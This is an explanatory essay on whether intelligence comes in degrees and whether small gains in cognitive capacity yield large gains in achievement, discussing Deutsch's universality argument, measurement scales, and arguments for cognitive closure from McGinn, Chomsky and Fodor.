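# Degrees of intelligence: whether small differences in cognitive capacity make large differences in what can be achieved

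## What it means to say that intelligence comes in degrees

Psychologists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use "intelligence" to mean, roughly, the ability to learn, reason and solve unfamiliar problems. People and species appear to differ in it, but thinkers disagree about how much the differences matter. Some, including the physicist David Deutsch, hold that any mind past a single threshold can in principle understand whatever can be understood, and that humans are past it. Others hold that intelligence still comes in degrees above the human level, so a mind modestly more capable than any human might solve problems that no one has yet solved.

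No chimpanzee can learn quantum theory, however well it is taught, but a physicist can learn it in a few years. Yet despite decades of work, no physicist has found a theory of quantum gravity, which would describe gravity consistently with quantum mechanics. Physicists may have failed because their cognitive capacity is too limited, as the chimpanzee's is for quantum theory, in which case a somewhat better mind would succeed. Or the failure may have another cause, such as missing experiments, in which case a better mind might get no further.

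The chimpanzee's failure differs somewhat from the physicists'. The chimpanzee fails to learn something that others have worked out and are willing to teach, while the physicists fail to discover something that nobody knows. Discovery is harder than learning for any mind. Thousands of students learn general relativity, but very few of them could have invented it. A true counterpart to the chimpanzee would be a physicist who could not grasp the finished theory even with every step explained. Nobody has observed such a case, but that proves little because nobody has had the theory to teach.

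### Two questions and four combinations

Much of the disagreement comes from treating questions about cognitive capacity and questions about achievement as the same. Cognitive capacity is what a mind can do by its own processing (its memory, speed, reliability and ability to learn). Achievement is what it gets done in the world with the knowledge, tools, colleagues, time and evidence it has. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives multiplying ten-digit numbers as an example of a task for which human working memory is too small. A schoolchild can do it with pencil and paper, which increase what she can achieve without changing her cognitive capacity.

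The threshold question is whether there is a level of capacity above which all minds could, given enough time, achieve the same things, or whether greater capacity keeps making new kinds of achievement possible. The returns question is how much more a mind achieves for a given increase in capacity, with knowledge, tools, time and evidence held fixed. Any answer to one question is consistent with any answer to the other.

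If capacity is graded and returns to it are steep, a small increase brings large gains, and a modestly better mind might well find a theory of quantum gravity. The mathematician I. J. Good took a view of this kind in 1965, when he predicted that a machine better than any human at designing machines would design a still better one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion".

Capacity could equally be graded and returns shallow. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, quotes a social-media post in which Chollet compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, as against making a tower taller: the ball can always be a little rounder, but beyond some point the improvement is marginal. (Towell himself thinks the post mostly wrong.)

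Computers illustrate a single threshold with steep returns. Given enough time and memory, every general-purpose computer can carry out the same computations. In principle, the slowest can forecast tomorrow's weather as well as the fastest, but it may not finish until after tomorrow. Two minds might likewise be able to understand all the same things, while one thinks a thousand times faster and finishes in a year what would take the other a thousand years.

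Noughts and crosses has a single threshold and flat returns after it. Once a player has learned never to lose, being cleverer doesn't improve her results against a competent opponent. Someone who agrees with Deutsch about the threshold, and thinks physics lacks experiments more than brainpower, holds a similar view of quantum gravity.

A graded capacity can still have thresholds. *Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) treats intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks, with a minimum below which the word does not apply (a rock, for example, cannot play tennis at all). Above that minimum, performance ranges from dismal to the best possible. A graded capacity tends to produce many thresholds, one for each task. If a proof requires a reasoner without notes to keep eight things in mind at once, a mind that can hold seven will fail and a mind that can hold eight may succeed. A small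 difference in degree between the two minds can therefore make a difference in kind in what they can do with that proof. The dispute is over whether there is one threshold that matters or a long series of them, some of which humans have not reached.

Another view is that it is misleading to describe intelligence in terms of more and less. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, contrast the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who places intelligence on a spectrum, with the primatologist Frans de Waal, who holds that different species can have different kinds of cognition that form no hierarchy.

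### Three definitions

Researchers have no agreed definition of intelligence, but most agree on some of its features. Of the 303 researchers Højer and colleagues surveyed, about 86 per cent counted generalization (coping with new types of data and situations) as relevant, about 83 per cent chose adaptability, and about 83 per cent chose reasoning. Only 55 per cent chose the achievement of goals, even though the best-known formal definition starts from goals.

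Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed dozens of earlier definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still treats theirs as one of the main candidates. They then turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

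Here Υ is the intelligence of the agent π. An environment μ is any task or world that sends the agent observations and rewards, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in it. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each additional bit, so success in simple environments counts most.

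Legg and Hutter test the formula on a series of toy agents. An agent that acts at random scores lowest, apart from any that try to fail. An agent that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward, and usually repeats the best, scores higher. It also scores higher than Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, because Deep Blue exploits no regularity outside chess. Extending the table's memory to two steps back raises the score again, as does planning two steps ahead. AIXI, an ideal agent that weighs every possible environment and future, scores highest, but no real computer could run it.

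On this definition intelligence comes in degrees, because every agent gets a score and the scores have a maximum. The size of a gap between two scores is harder to interpret. A world whose shortest description is 1,000 bits long carries a weight of 2^(−1000), or about 1 in 10^301. Two agents that differed only in their mastery of that world would have practically the same score, even if the world contained an entire advanced science that only one of them had mastered. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that complexity depends somewhat on the computer that runs the programs, and that a change of computer can reverse the order of two agents. The score also can't be computed exactly, since no procedure finds the shortest program in every case.

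Psychologists start from test results. When many people take tests of different abilities, such as vocabulary, spatial reasoning and arithmetic, those who do well on one tend to do well on the others. Charles Spearman called the common component g, for general intelligence, and a person's scores on a varied set of tests give an estimate of it. People plainly have more or less of g. But g summarises how the members of a population differ and does not measure how much ability they all share, and we cannot tell from a study of people alone where a chimpanzee or a machine would stand.

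Chollet's own definition of intelligence is the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills. He considers a high level of skill weak evidence of intelligence by itself, because a designer can produce skill at any one task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited practice. If two beginners reach the same standard at chess, the one who needed fewer games is the more intelligent, other things being equal. Chollet writes that general intelligence "is not a binary property" but a spectrum. A system's position on it depends on the range of tasks considered, how efficiently the system learns across that range, and how much the new tasks differ from familiar ones. The definition also suggests an upper limit, since a learner cannot extract more from an experience than the experience contains, but Chollet sees no reason to assume that humans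 have reached it.

The definitions draw the line between capacity and achievement in different places. Chollet's comes closest to describing capacity alone, because it subtracts prior knowledge and practice. Legg and Hutter score performance regardless of how the agent achieves it, although an agent that learns quickly from experience will collect more reward. Barack and Jaegle argue that the two cannot be separated, because intelligence belongs to the agent together with its context, including its language, tools and the other agents around it, and performance will generally change if the context does. This is a good reason to be careful about measurement, but it is less clearly an objection to the distinction, since one can still hold the context fixed, change the agent, and see what happens.

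### What kind of scale

Scales differ in the comparisons they support. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, equal gaps also stand for equal differences. Celsius is an interval scale, but its zero is arbitrary, so 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. "Twice as much" is meaningful only on a ratio scale, which has a true zero, as length and weight do.

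The German psychologist William Stern introduced the intelligence quotient, or IQ, as a child's mental age divided by the child's real age. After multiplication by 100, a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. *William Stern*, a recent paper on his work, quotes him as calling the number on its own at best "a first crude approximation". The quotient made no sense for adults, and testers have since abandoned it. They now compare a person's raw score with those of a reference group and map the resulting rank onto a bell curve with an average of 100 and, usually, a standard deviation of 15. A score of 115 means that the person did better than about 84 per cent of the group, and a score of 130 means better than about 98 per cent.

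This procedure ranks people without measuring how far apart they are. If a thousand runners all finished a marathon within the same minute, and an official converted their places into a "running quotient" by the same method, the winner would get nearly 150 and the last finisher just over 50. They would get the same scores if hours had separated them. IQ scores alone therefore cannot show whether the gap between an average person and a great physicist is large or small compared with the gap between either of them and a chimpanzee.

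"Twice as intelligent" has no meaning on such a scale either. A score of 140 is twice a score of 70 only because testers chose an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. On a scale with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would score about 767 and 300, a ratio of about 2.6. Haier (2014), in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, criticizes studies that claimed to have raised intelligence through short courses of mental training, on the grounds that test scores are not units like inches or grams. *A Misuse of IQ Scores*, a 2018 paper on the diagnosis of learning disabilities, classes the scores as "at best" ordinal, in which case the step from 100 to 110 need not be the same difference in intelligence as the step from 130 to 140. Very high scores become meaningless. An IQ of 300 would lie more than 13 standard deviations above the average, and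 *it’s not even clear what it would mean to be a 300-IQ human*, a comment on an internet forum, puts its rarity at about one person in 10^40. There will never be that many people, and the rarity of such a score doesn't establish what a person who had it could do.

Chess ratings carry more information. In the Elo system, the difference D between two players' ratings fixes the share of points that the stronger player should expect, with a draw counting as half a point:

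expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Under the Elo model, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to take 10/11 of the points, which is odds of 10 to 1. A gap of 800 gives odds of 100 to 1, and a gap of 100 gives about 64 per cent of the points. The model assigns the same odds to a given gap anywhere on the list, so Elo works as an interval scale. Its zero is arbitrary, so a player rated 2,800 is not twice as good as one rated 1,400. Elo also measures only achievement against opponents, so a 400-point gap might reflect a great deal of additional memory, speed or depth of calculation, or very little.

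Whether small differences in intelligence produce large differences in achievement depends on how intelligence is measured. Suppose achievement is proportional to e^c, where c is capacity. If capacity is relabelled as C = e^c, every mind keeps its place in the order, but achievement now rises only in proportion to C. Both labellings are equally valid on an ordinal scale, so "steep", "shallow" and "a small difference in intelligence" have no fixed meaning there. A small difference has a definite meaning once the scale is specified, as in thinking twice as fast, holding one more item in memory, or making one error per hundred steps instead of two. The gap between an average adult and a first-rate physicist can also serve as a reference point, but it is not a unit of measurement.

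### One quantity or many

The discussion so far has assumed that intelligence is a single quantity. For humans, a good deal of evidence supports this. Legg and Hutter, reviewing the psychology, report that standard tests all measure approximately the same thing, that the results are stable over a person's life, and that they predict academic performance. But several psychologists have proposed separate abilities. Louis Thurstone counted seven, and Howard Gardner argued for several distinct "intelligences", including a musical and a bodily one. Positive correlations between test scores do not rule out separate abilities. A common compromise is a hierarchy with general intelligence, or g, at the top and more specialised abilities below, so a person can have both a high g and a particular gift for music.

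It is doubtful that g is general in any wider sense. Chollet compares it to physical fitness. Good runners tend to be better than average at swimming and sit-ups, so a statistician would find a general factor of fitness, but even the fittest person could not survive on the surface of Venus. He thinks human thought is specialised in the same way. People are remarkably good at finding a short route through a modest number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest mechanical rules. Intelligence tests would not reveal such weaknesses, because they include only tasks that humans can do.

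In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) extend the argument to machines. They reject what they call the linear model, on which all intelligent beings can be ranked on one line from less to more intelligent. Like Legg and Hutter, they understand general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment. But they argue that there are enormously many goals and environments, and no privileged way to sort or weight them, so weightings that are about equally reasonable will give the same system very different overall scores. They conclude that general intelligence is a matter of degree, but a "massively multidimensional" one.

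AI systems, in their terms, have "strange intelligence": superhuman ability in some areas, subhuman ability in others, and surprising errors even in their strong areas. Humans have "familiar intelligence" only in the sense that we are used to its pattern. A bizarre mistake does not show that a system lacks great general ability, just as optical illusions do not show that people lack it. Nor does a high IQ score show that a machine has the abilities that go with such a score in people, because the correlation between solving test puzzles and coping with the world holds, at best, "in one species". Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, draw a similar conclusion about testing AI models. They would add profiles to the usual rankings, because one model may be more accurate than another but worse at judging its own certainty.

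Some critics go further and conclude that the idea of an intelligence above the human level makes no sense, or that such an intelligence could not exist. In a 2017 essay on his site The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel contrasts two pictures of intelligence, a dial that runs from mouse to Einstein and beyond, and Darwin's tangled bank, where many creatures each fit a niche. He appeals to the "no free lunch" theorems, which state that any two search methods perform equally well on average over every possible problem. He argues that gains in one place bring losses elsewhere, and that a mind superior at everything can no more be built than an organism that outcompetes every other in every habitat. The theorems give this argument little support because, as Chollet points out, they give equal weight to all conceivable problems, and problems in the actual universe are not distributed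 that way. Hoel concedes this and relies on a looser principle of trade-offs. A reader's reply beneath the essay seems right that trade-offs have not stopped humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, and that they may begin to limit intelligence only far above the human level. Hoel has since added that individual AI systems now do very well across multiple tasks, though he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

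Both sides agree that intelligence has many dimensions. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns of superintelligent machines, answers its title with "No" but maintains that there are levels AI has not reached. The two claims are compatible. If one mind does at least as well as another at every task in some range, and better at several, it comes out ahead however those tasks are weighted, so the arbitrariness that Chilson and Schwitzgebel identify does not affect the ranking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", relies on this kind of comparison and needs no total score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that machines will meet it, because they expect some human advantages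 to last as long as the architectures differ. Superiority over a narrower range of tasks would be enough for quantum gravity. A machine that could not tie a shoelace might still be better than every living physicist at each part of theoretical physics.

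## The argument that there is only one threshold

Deutsch's belief in a single threshold rests on a discovery about computers. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a kind of imaginary machine that works on a paper tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. At each step the machine reads one square. A short, fixed table of rules then determines what it writes there, whether it moves left or right, and which of a few internal states it enters. Turing showed that one such machine can compute anything that the others can. If someone writes another machine's table on its tape, it can look up each rule in turn and carry out the other machine's steps. We now call the table on the tape a program. A machine is universal if it can run any such program, given enough tape and time.

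Extra instructions make a universal machine faster or more convenient, but they don't let it compute any new functions. A processor with no instruction for multiplication can multiply by adding repeatedly. An engineer can build every other operation on ones and zeros from a single operation, "nand", which gives 0 if both its inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1. No universal machine, however fast, can solve certain problems, such as deciding for every program whether it will ever stop.

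Simpler devices can do less. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and no tape. Suppose an automaton with ten states has to check whether brackets match, accepting "(())" and rejecting "(()". As it reads ten opening brackets, it passes through eleven situations, counting the one before the first bracket, so it must be in the same state at least twice, perhaps after three brackets and again after seven. Its state is its only memory, so it cannot distinguish those two situations. If three closing brackets come next, it will give the same answer in both cases, although the brackets match only in the first. An automaton with a million states fails in the same way on a longer row. A machine with a tape can count the unclosed brackets, so it can check nesting of any depth.

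The computer scientist Scott Aaronson applied this to minds in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), objecting to the idea that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. He compared it to expecting models of computation as far beyond Turing machines as Turing machines are beyond finite automata. We know that expectation is mistaken, because past a certain point every machine can simulate every other, though at different speeds. A being that thought ten thousand times faster than us would be impressive, he wrote, but we could still understand its history by "playing it in extreme slow motion".

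### Rees and Deutsch

Martin Rees, the British astronomer and then president of the Royal Society, argued several times in 2010 that human understanding might have limits. Brahmand, a news site, reported his suggestion that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In an essay for The Times, quoted in Gizmodo's *Are there phenomena in the universe that will always be beyond human comprehension?*, he wrote that a unified theory of physics might elude us. The Daily Mail (2010) repeated his remark to The Sunday Times that the fine structure of empty space could be too complex for "unaided human brains". In December, he wrote in the New Statesman (2010) that efforts to understand our own brains would probably reach a limit before physics did.

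Deutsch replied the next year in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, reproduces the passage, in which he rejects Rees's chimpanzee comparison. He argues that if we lack only speed or memory, we can understand the matter with the help of computers, as people have long done with pencil and paper. If we could not understand it with any amount of equipment, then Rees is claiming that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

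Rees maintained his position in *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding* (2014), writing that the human intellect "may hit the buffers". The title is the belief he wanted scientists to abandon. He answered Deutsch in a 2017 essay, which Confluence republished as *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its limits*. He accepts Deutsch's claim that any process is computable in principle, but says that computing something is not the same as having "an insightful comprehension of it".

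His example is the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate pattern that comes from a very short rule. Choose a complex number c, which is a point on a two-dimensional plane, start with z = 0, and keep replacing z with z² + c. If z does not grow without limit, c belongs to the set. A modest computer can plot the set from a few lines of code, but no human given only the code could visualise the result as we visualise a square or a circle.

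### The steps of Deutsch's argument

Deutsch put the argument most briefly in an essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could think as generally as a person. As Deutsch (2019) wrote in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, all thinking is computation, and any computer with a universal set of basic operations can emulate any other. "Hence human brains can think anything that AGIs can", subject only to limits of speed and memory, which technology can equalise. With the steps written out separately, it runs as follows:

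1. Human brains are universal computers.
2. Compared with any other mind, they can therefore fall short only in speed or memory, and tools can supply both.
3. Creating and understanding explanations requires nothing beyond computation.
4. So whatever any mind can explain, humans can understand, and no mind differs from ours in kind.

Deutsch calls a being of this sort a universal explainer. He doesn't claim that people will in fact explain everything, or that they will do it as quickly as some other mind.

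In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *David Deutsch - AI, America, Fun, & Bayes* (2022), Deutsch argued that if another species had special machinery for concepts that we lack, an artificial device could do the same job. He said such machinery can only be a computer of some sort, connected to the rest of the brain by electrical and chemical signals, and a device could be built that computed the same signals. If someone were born without the part of the brain that produces mathematical insight, or love, engineers could in principle fit a replacement.

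### Memory, paper and brain implants

The claim that brains are universal has good support, at least for people with pen and paper. With enough paper and time, a patient person can carry out any computation by following a Turing machine's table by hand. Deutsch also needs the converse, that a computer could do whatever a brain does. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he derives this from physics, arguing that a program can in principle emulate, to any level of detail, anything the laws of physics require an object to do. It follows that any alien or artificial mind that obeys those laws is equivalent to some program, which a person could run by hand.

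A brain without paper has a finite memory, so strictly speaking it is a finite automaton with an enormous number of states, as is any laptop. One participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* concludes that there is "no jump to universality because there is no jump to infinity". Another replies that people can make more memory whenever they need it. The reply seems right for practical purposes, because people can usually get more paper when they run out, and a binary tally of only 300 digits can count more brackets than there are atoms in the observable universe.

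Memory involves more than storage, however. A reader can attend to only a few items at a time and has to remember what the symbols on the other pages were for. Another participant in that discussion observes that Einstein's notes helped him because the important points went back into his brain, where he could reason with them. Someone who could never bring the main ideas together would not get the same help from a million pages of correct working.

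Deutsch's remedy is to enlarge the brain itself. This may well be possible one day, but it changes his claim, because physics that people need implants to follow is beyond people as they are now. Rees spoke in 2010 of "unaided" brains, and his 2017 essay leaves open whether the later intellects that might succeed where we fail would be electronic or "organic post-humans". A human with enough added hardware might count as one of these, so much of the disagreement is about whether to call such a being one of us. Deutsch has good reason to say yes, since people already count someone who uses a calculator as doing arithmetic, but physicists without implants would still be unable to follow the physics.

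### What can be computed and what can be finished

Deutsch's argument concerns what minds could do "in principle", with no limit on time. In practice, time limits matter a great deal, because some computable tasks would take too long to finish. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years to complete a task of 2^100 steps (about 1.3 × 10^30), which is nearly 3,000 times the present age of the universe.

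Deutsch accepts this. The travelling-salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities, and he told Patel that there are many versions of it that we couldn't solve in the age of the universe. With 30 cities there are about 4.4 × 10^30 possible round trips, so checking them all is hopeless. A better method records the shortest way through each subset of the cities, so that it never has to work it out twice. This takes about a trillion steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second could finish in about a quarter of an hour.

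The two methods compute the same function, so universality does not distinguish between them. The better method owes its advantage to an idea that somebody had to find. Turing's result implies that a person can use the method once she has it. She could eventually find it by listing every possible program and testing each, but that search may itself take more than 2^100 steps. In any realistic period, a mind that has useful ideas sooner will solve problems that a slower mind does not. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy describes computational complexity theory as basically the study of how much more one can achieve as computing resources increase. This is a separate subject from what is computable at all.

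Deutsch's argument is stronger for learning than for discovery. A proof that would take trillions of years to find by blind search may take an afternoon to check. If a machine found a theory of quantum gravity and could explain it in steps of ordinary size, physicists might understand it even though they would never have found it themselves. The argument is less reassuring if even the shortest explanation is astronomically long.

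Aaronson conjectures that for every possible AI there is a number k such that a reasonably intelligent human could understand the AI if it ran k times slower, and he allows that k might be something like 10^20. At that rate, following one second of the machine's thought would take more than three trillion years. Aaronson would call this difference quantitative, and in his sense it is, but no human could live long enough to understand the AI this way.

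### Running a program and understanding it

Rees objects to the claim that explanation requires only computation, but the Mandelbrot set is an imperfect example because visualising something is different from understanding it. Mathematicians can't picture the whole set from its formula either, but they have proved a good deal about it, including that it is all in one piece. There is also no reason to suppose that a superior mind would need to picture it.

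A participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* offers a better case. He says that in kindergarten he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, the "and", "or" and "not" on which computers run, and so could have performed any computational operation. With enough paper, he could have worked through the mathematics of semiconductors. But he would have had no idea why he was doing it or how it related to anything else, and if he had forgotten a step, he could not have worked it out again.

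The philosopher John Searle made a similar point with his "Chinese room". A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written instructions for answering Chinese messages. His answers are perfect, but he doesn't understand them. Some philosophers reply that the whole system of man and instructions understands Chinese. Even if they are right, the reply doesn't help Deutsch, because he needs the person to understand. If a physicist emulated an alien mind by hand, the alien's thoughts might occur in the paperwork without the physicist having them herself.

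A defender of Deutsch in the same discussion says, apparently correctly, that Deutsch never equated a universal computer with a universal explainer. In a later chapter of the book, Deutsch says there could conceivably be other levels of universality between an AI and a universal explainer. He "tentatively" assumes there are none, because the relevant abilities all seem to have arrived together in humans. Deutsch is therefore adding a conjecture about the universality of human explanation to an established result about the universality of computation. The short version of his argument in the 2019 essay makes the conjecture look like a consequence of the result.

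Deutsch's remarks about apes show how much depends on the conjecture. When Patel asked whether people who cannot read a form could learn quantum computing, Deutsch replied that he would guess an ape's brain could run a fully human mind if someone made intricate enough changes to its neurons. If he is right, people differ from apes mainly in their program, not in the power of their hardware. In that case, apes have always had suitable hardware but have never understood quantum theory, so universal hardware is not enough for understanding. Turing's work does not rule out a program that surpasses the human one as much as the human one surpasses the ape's.

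Deutsch would answer that the ability to create explanations is all or nothing. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he thinks that all new knowledge comes from guessing and criticising guesses, and that any thinking being must do this in fundamentally the same way. On this view, a mind that can guess and criticise without restriction has no further capacity to gain. But Deutsch needs to show that a mind that can guess and criticise can do so without restriction. Two minds might both guess and criticise, yet one might never produce some kinds of guesses because of how it evolved. The philosopher Colin McGinn and the linguist Noam Chomsky have argued that human minds have limits of roughly this kind.

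Such limits would not make the world inexplicable. Chimpanzees cannot understand quantum theory, and nobody thinks that this makes it supernatural. Deutsch's complaint is stronger as advice about research. A scientist could excuse any failure by saying "It is beyond us", and one who accepted that excuse would have no reason to look for a better idea. But a limit may exist even if it is bad policy to assume one.

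The conjecture still has some support. People often begin by following a procedure blindly and come to understand it as they learn to treat a long series of steps as a single idea. The participant who described his kindergarten self adds that in early high school he could probably have followed the physics with some extra effort. Humans have also understood things very remote from anything their ancestors dealt with, which Rees himself finds remarkable. But nobody has shown that people can always keep turning steps into ideas. A thought that no human could have would not appear in a list of our known failures, so the lack of examples is weak evidence for the conjecture.

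### What Deutsch says about differences between people

If everyone is a universal explainer, it is puzzling that some people learn physics so much more easily than others. In the interview, Patel said that more than a fifth of Americans in a national literacy survey were at the lowest level, unable, for example, to find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether they too could understand quantum computing, and Deutsch said yes. Brain damage or running out of speed or memory can put a task out of reach, but Deutsch regards other differences as differences in software, meaning the knowledge, interests and habits of thought that a person has acquired or was born with.

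Deutsch compares this with learning a language. The writer Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin and has a brain capable of learning it, Deutsch says, but he never will because he doesn't want it enough to go through the process. When circumstances forced some of Deutsch's relatives to emigrate, they learned languages they had never meant to learn. Someone who has grown up thinking in terms of pride and fear, he says, would have to learn a whole culture, not just its vocabulary, before quantum computing made sense.

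Hall goes further. According to *Universality and IQ*, a podcast episode that compares his views with Patel's, he argues that universality gives all people the same capacity to learn and so makes them equally intelligent. On his view, they differ only in their interest in the knowledge that society happens to value. This doesn't follow, since people who can all understand the same things may still learn at very different speeds. Deutsch's "software" explanation might be right, but it needs evidence about people, and Patel cites twin studies against it. Deutsch also grants that software can be genetic, and denies only that this makes it unchangeable.

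In the 2019 essay, Deutsch separates potential from achievement even more sharply. He writes that our ancestors could already think creatively, yet they produced almost no innovations for hundreds of thousands of years. He blames cultures that trained children to conform so thoroughly that as adults they could not consider doing things differently. The claim about prehistoric upbringing is speculative, and he infers it largely from the lack of progress it is supposed to explain. Still, on his account, a population of universal explainers can be past the threshold and achieve almost nothing for an extremely long time.

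### A sharp threshold and a smooth approach

AI researchers have had a version of this debate about machines. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts a sharp discontinuity in what AI systems can do when they reach artificial general intelligence. Its author explains in the comments that the prediction depends on general intelligence being something a system either has or lacks, and that practically all humans have it.

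In another comment the author traces this to Turing. A universally capable system needs a way to construct arbitrary mathematical objects, so that it can describe surroundings unlike any it has encountered, and a general method for using those objects. A system with only the first ability could build a good model of something new but couldn't use it to make plans.

One critic in the discussion accepts that universality is binary but doesn't expect a jump. The critic argues that the underlying variables, such as how complex and general a system's learned rules of thumb are, probably improve fairly continuously, and that the system becomes universal when they pass some level. The author replies that crossing that level changes how a system develops, because it no longer depends on trial and error or other outside feedback to improve its rules of thumb and can build one new abstraction on another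 by itself. The critic answers that AI research already contains feedback loops, since better AI helps researchers build better AI, and sees no reason why the new loop should be much more powerful.

A simple model shows how both could be partly right. Suppose that each new idea a system has leads to r further ideas on average. If r is below 1, the chain dies out after an average total of 1/(1 − r) ideas, which is 10 when r is 0.9 and 100 when r is 0.99. If r is above 1, the chain can go on forever. So although r may rise smoothly, the ability to continue forever is all or nothing. After 20 rounds, a system with r = 0.99 produces on average 0.82 new ideas a round for each one it started with, and a system with r = 1.01 produces 1.22, so an observer would hardly notice that they were on opposite sides of a threshold. After 500 rounds, the averages are about 0.007 and 145. How abrupt the change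 looks therefore depends on how quickly the rounds go by and how long anyone watches.

The binary view also allows for many degrees of intelligence above the threshold. Its defender in the LessWrong discussion considers a test in which an AI is given only what people knew in 1940 and must make the major discoveries of the next 80 years. He concedes that most humans would fail it too, because "not all generally-intelligent entities are scientific geniuses", and he expects only a system far more capable than a minimal AGI to pass.

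## The argument that some truths lie beyond human minds

Some people who reject Deutsch's conjecture expect some truths to be beyond us however long we work on them, just as atomic physics is beyond rats and monkeys. They argue that human brains evolved, as the brains of those animals did.

### McGinn, Chomsky and Fodor

McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), calls this condition cognitive closure. A type of mind M is cognitively closed to a property P exactly when "the concept-forming procedures at M's disposal cannot extend to a grasp of P", and to a theory T exactly when those procedures cannot extend to an understanding of T. The definition concerns types of mind, so one person's failure to grasp something doesn't show that human minds are closed to it if other people succeed. Closure also doesn't make a property unreal or supernatural. Monkeys presumably cannot form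 the concept of an electron, but their bodies contain electrons.

McGinn compares humans with other animals. Monkeys can understand some things that rats cannot, and humans some things that monkeys cannot. Armadillos cannot do elementary arithmetic. He argues that minds are biological products with particular strengths and blind spots, so nobody should expect the human mind to understand everything.

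His own candidate for a closed question is how brains produce consciousness. Through introspection we know our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. We perceive the brain as an object spread out in space, and he thinks no spatial property could explain experience. He holds that people form concepts of things they have never observed by extending what they have observed, as when they think of molecules as very small objects. He concludes that extending observations of the brain in this way would not lead to the property that explains consciousness.

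In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) calls it a "truism" that there are limits to what human minds can understand. The genes that enable us to grow arms and legs also prevent us from growing wings, and he expects the genes that give us our capacity for thought to limit it too. Rats, he says, never learn to run a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers (for example, turning right at the second, third, fifth and seventh junctions), because they lack the concept. He calls a question a "problem" if human minds are equipped to solve it and a "mystery" if they are not. By this definition, the mechanism of heredity was a problem even before anyone knew about DNA. Mysteries are relative to a species, so a mystery for rats may be easy for us to solve.

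Chomsky also replies to Deutsch's claim that progress has no bounds. He points out that infinite is not the same as limitless, since there are infinitely many English sentences and none of them is Greek. Scientists could likewise go on finding better explanations forever without ever reaching some others, though this doesn't show that any explanations are actually out of their range.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a more general argument in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* (Vlerick, 2014) sets it out in steps. Any mind must have some built-in structure, since things without it, such as bricks, don't learn anything. Structure restricts what a mind can think, so every mind, including ours, will be unable to think some truths. Because the argument doesn't depend on evolution, it would apply equally to an alien or a machine. Fodor also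 believed that people are born with all their basic concepts and can only recombine them, so they may lack the concepts that true science needs. Vlerick finds this view of concepts implausible, because it implies that Aristotle already had the ingredients for the concept of a proton.

### From other species to ours

With its premises written out, the argument from animals is:

1. Every other species we know of is closed to some truths.
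2. It is closed because its brain has a particular structure, which suits it to some tasks and not to others.
3. Human brains have a particular structure too.
4. So humans are probably closed to some truths.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. The last is an induction from other species to humans, and it is only as strong as the resemblance between them. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, suggest that other animals may resemble adding machines, which have a fixed range of tasks, while humans with their tools resemble universal computers. Someone who had examined every calculating machine in use in 1930 might have concluded that all machines have a fixed range. That would have been wrong about the computers that followed, although they too have limits, since there are problems no computer can solve. The induction is therefore better evidence that humans have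 some limits than that our limits are like a rat's.

Humans also have limits that are easy to prove but uninteresting. For example, some true statements of arithmetic are too long for any brain to store. Fodor and McGinn mean more important truths, such as a theory that would explain a part of nature. We can learn little from the animal cases about how many such theories are beyond us. We understand prime numbers, so we can test rats on them and find that the rats fail, but no one has been in a position to test us in this way.

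Vlerick objects to the inference that some truths must be closed to a mind because its structure limits how it can represent things. He argues that the same thing can usually be represented in several ways. He imagines one creature that locates a point by two coordinates and another that repeatedly divides space into smaller squares and picks the one containing the point. Neither could use the other's method, but both can locate any point as precisely as they like. The example shows that closure doesn't follow from structure alone, but it leaves open whether human minds are closed to some truths, because it depends on both creatures being able to refine their descriptions without limit. If the second creature couldn't draw a square narrower than a metre, it couldn't distinguish two points inside one of its smallest squares.

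### Whether a question we can ask is one we can answer

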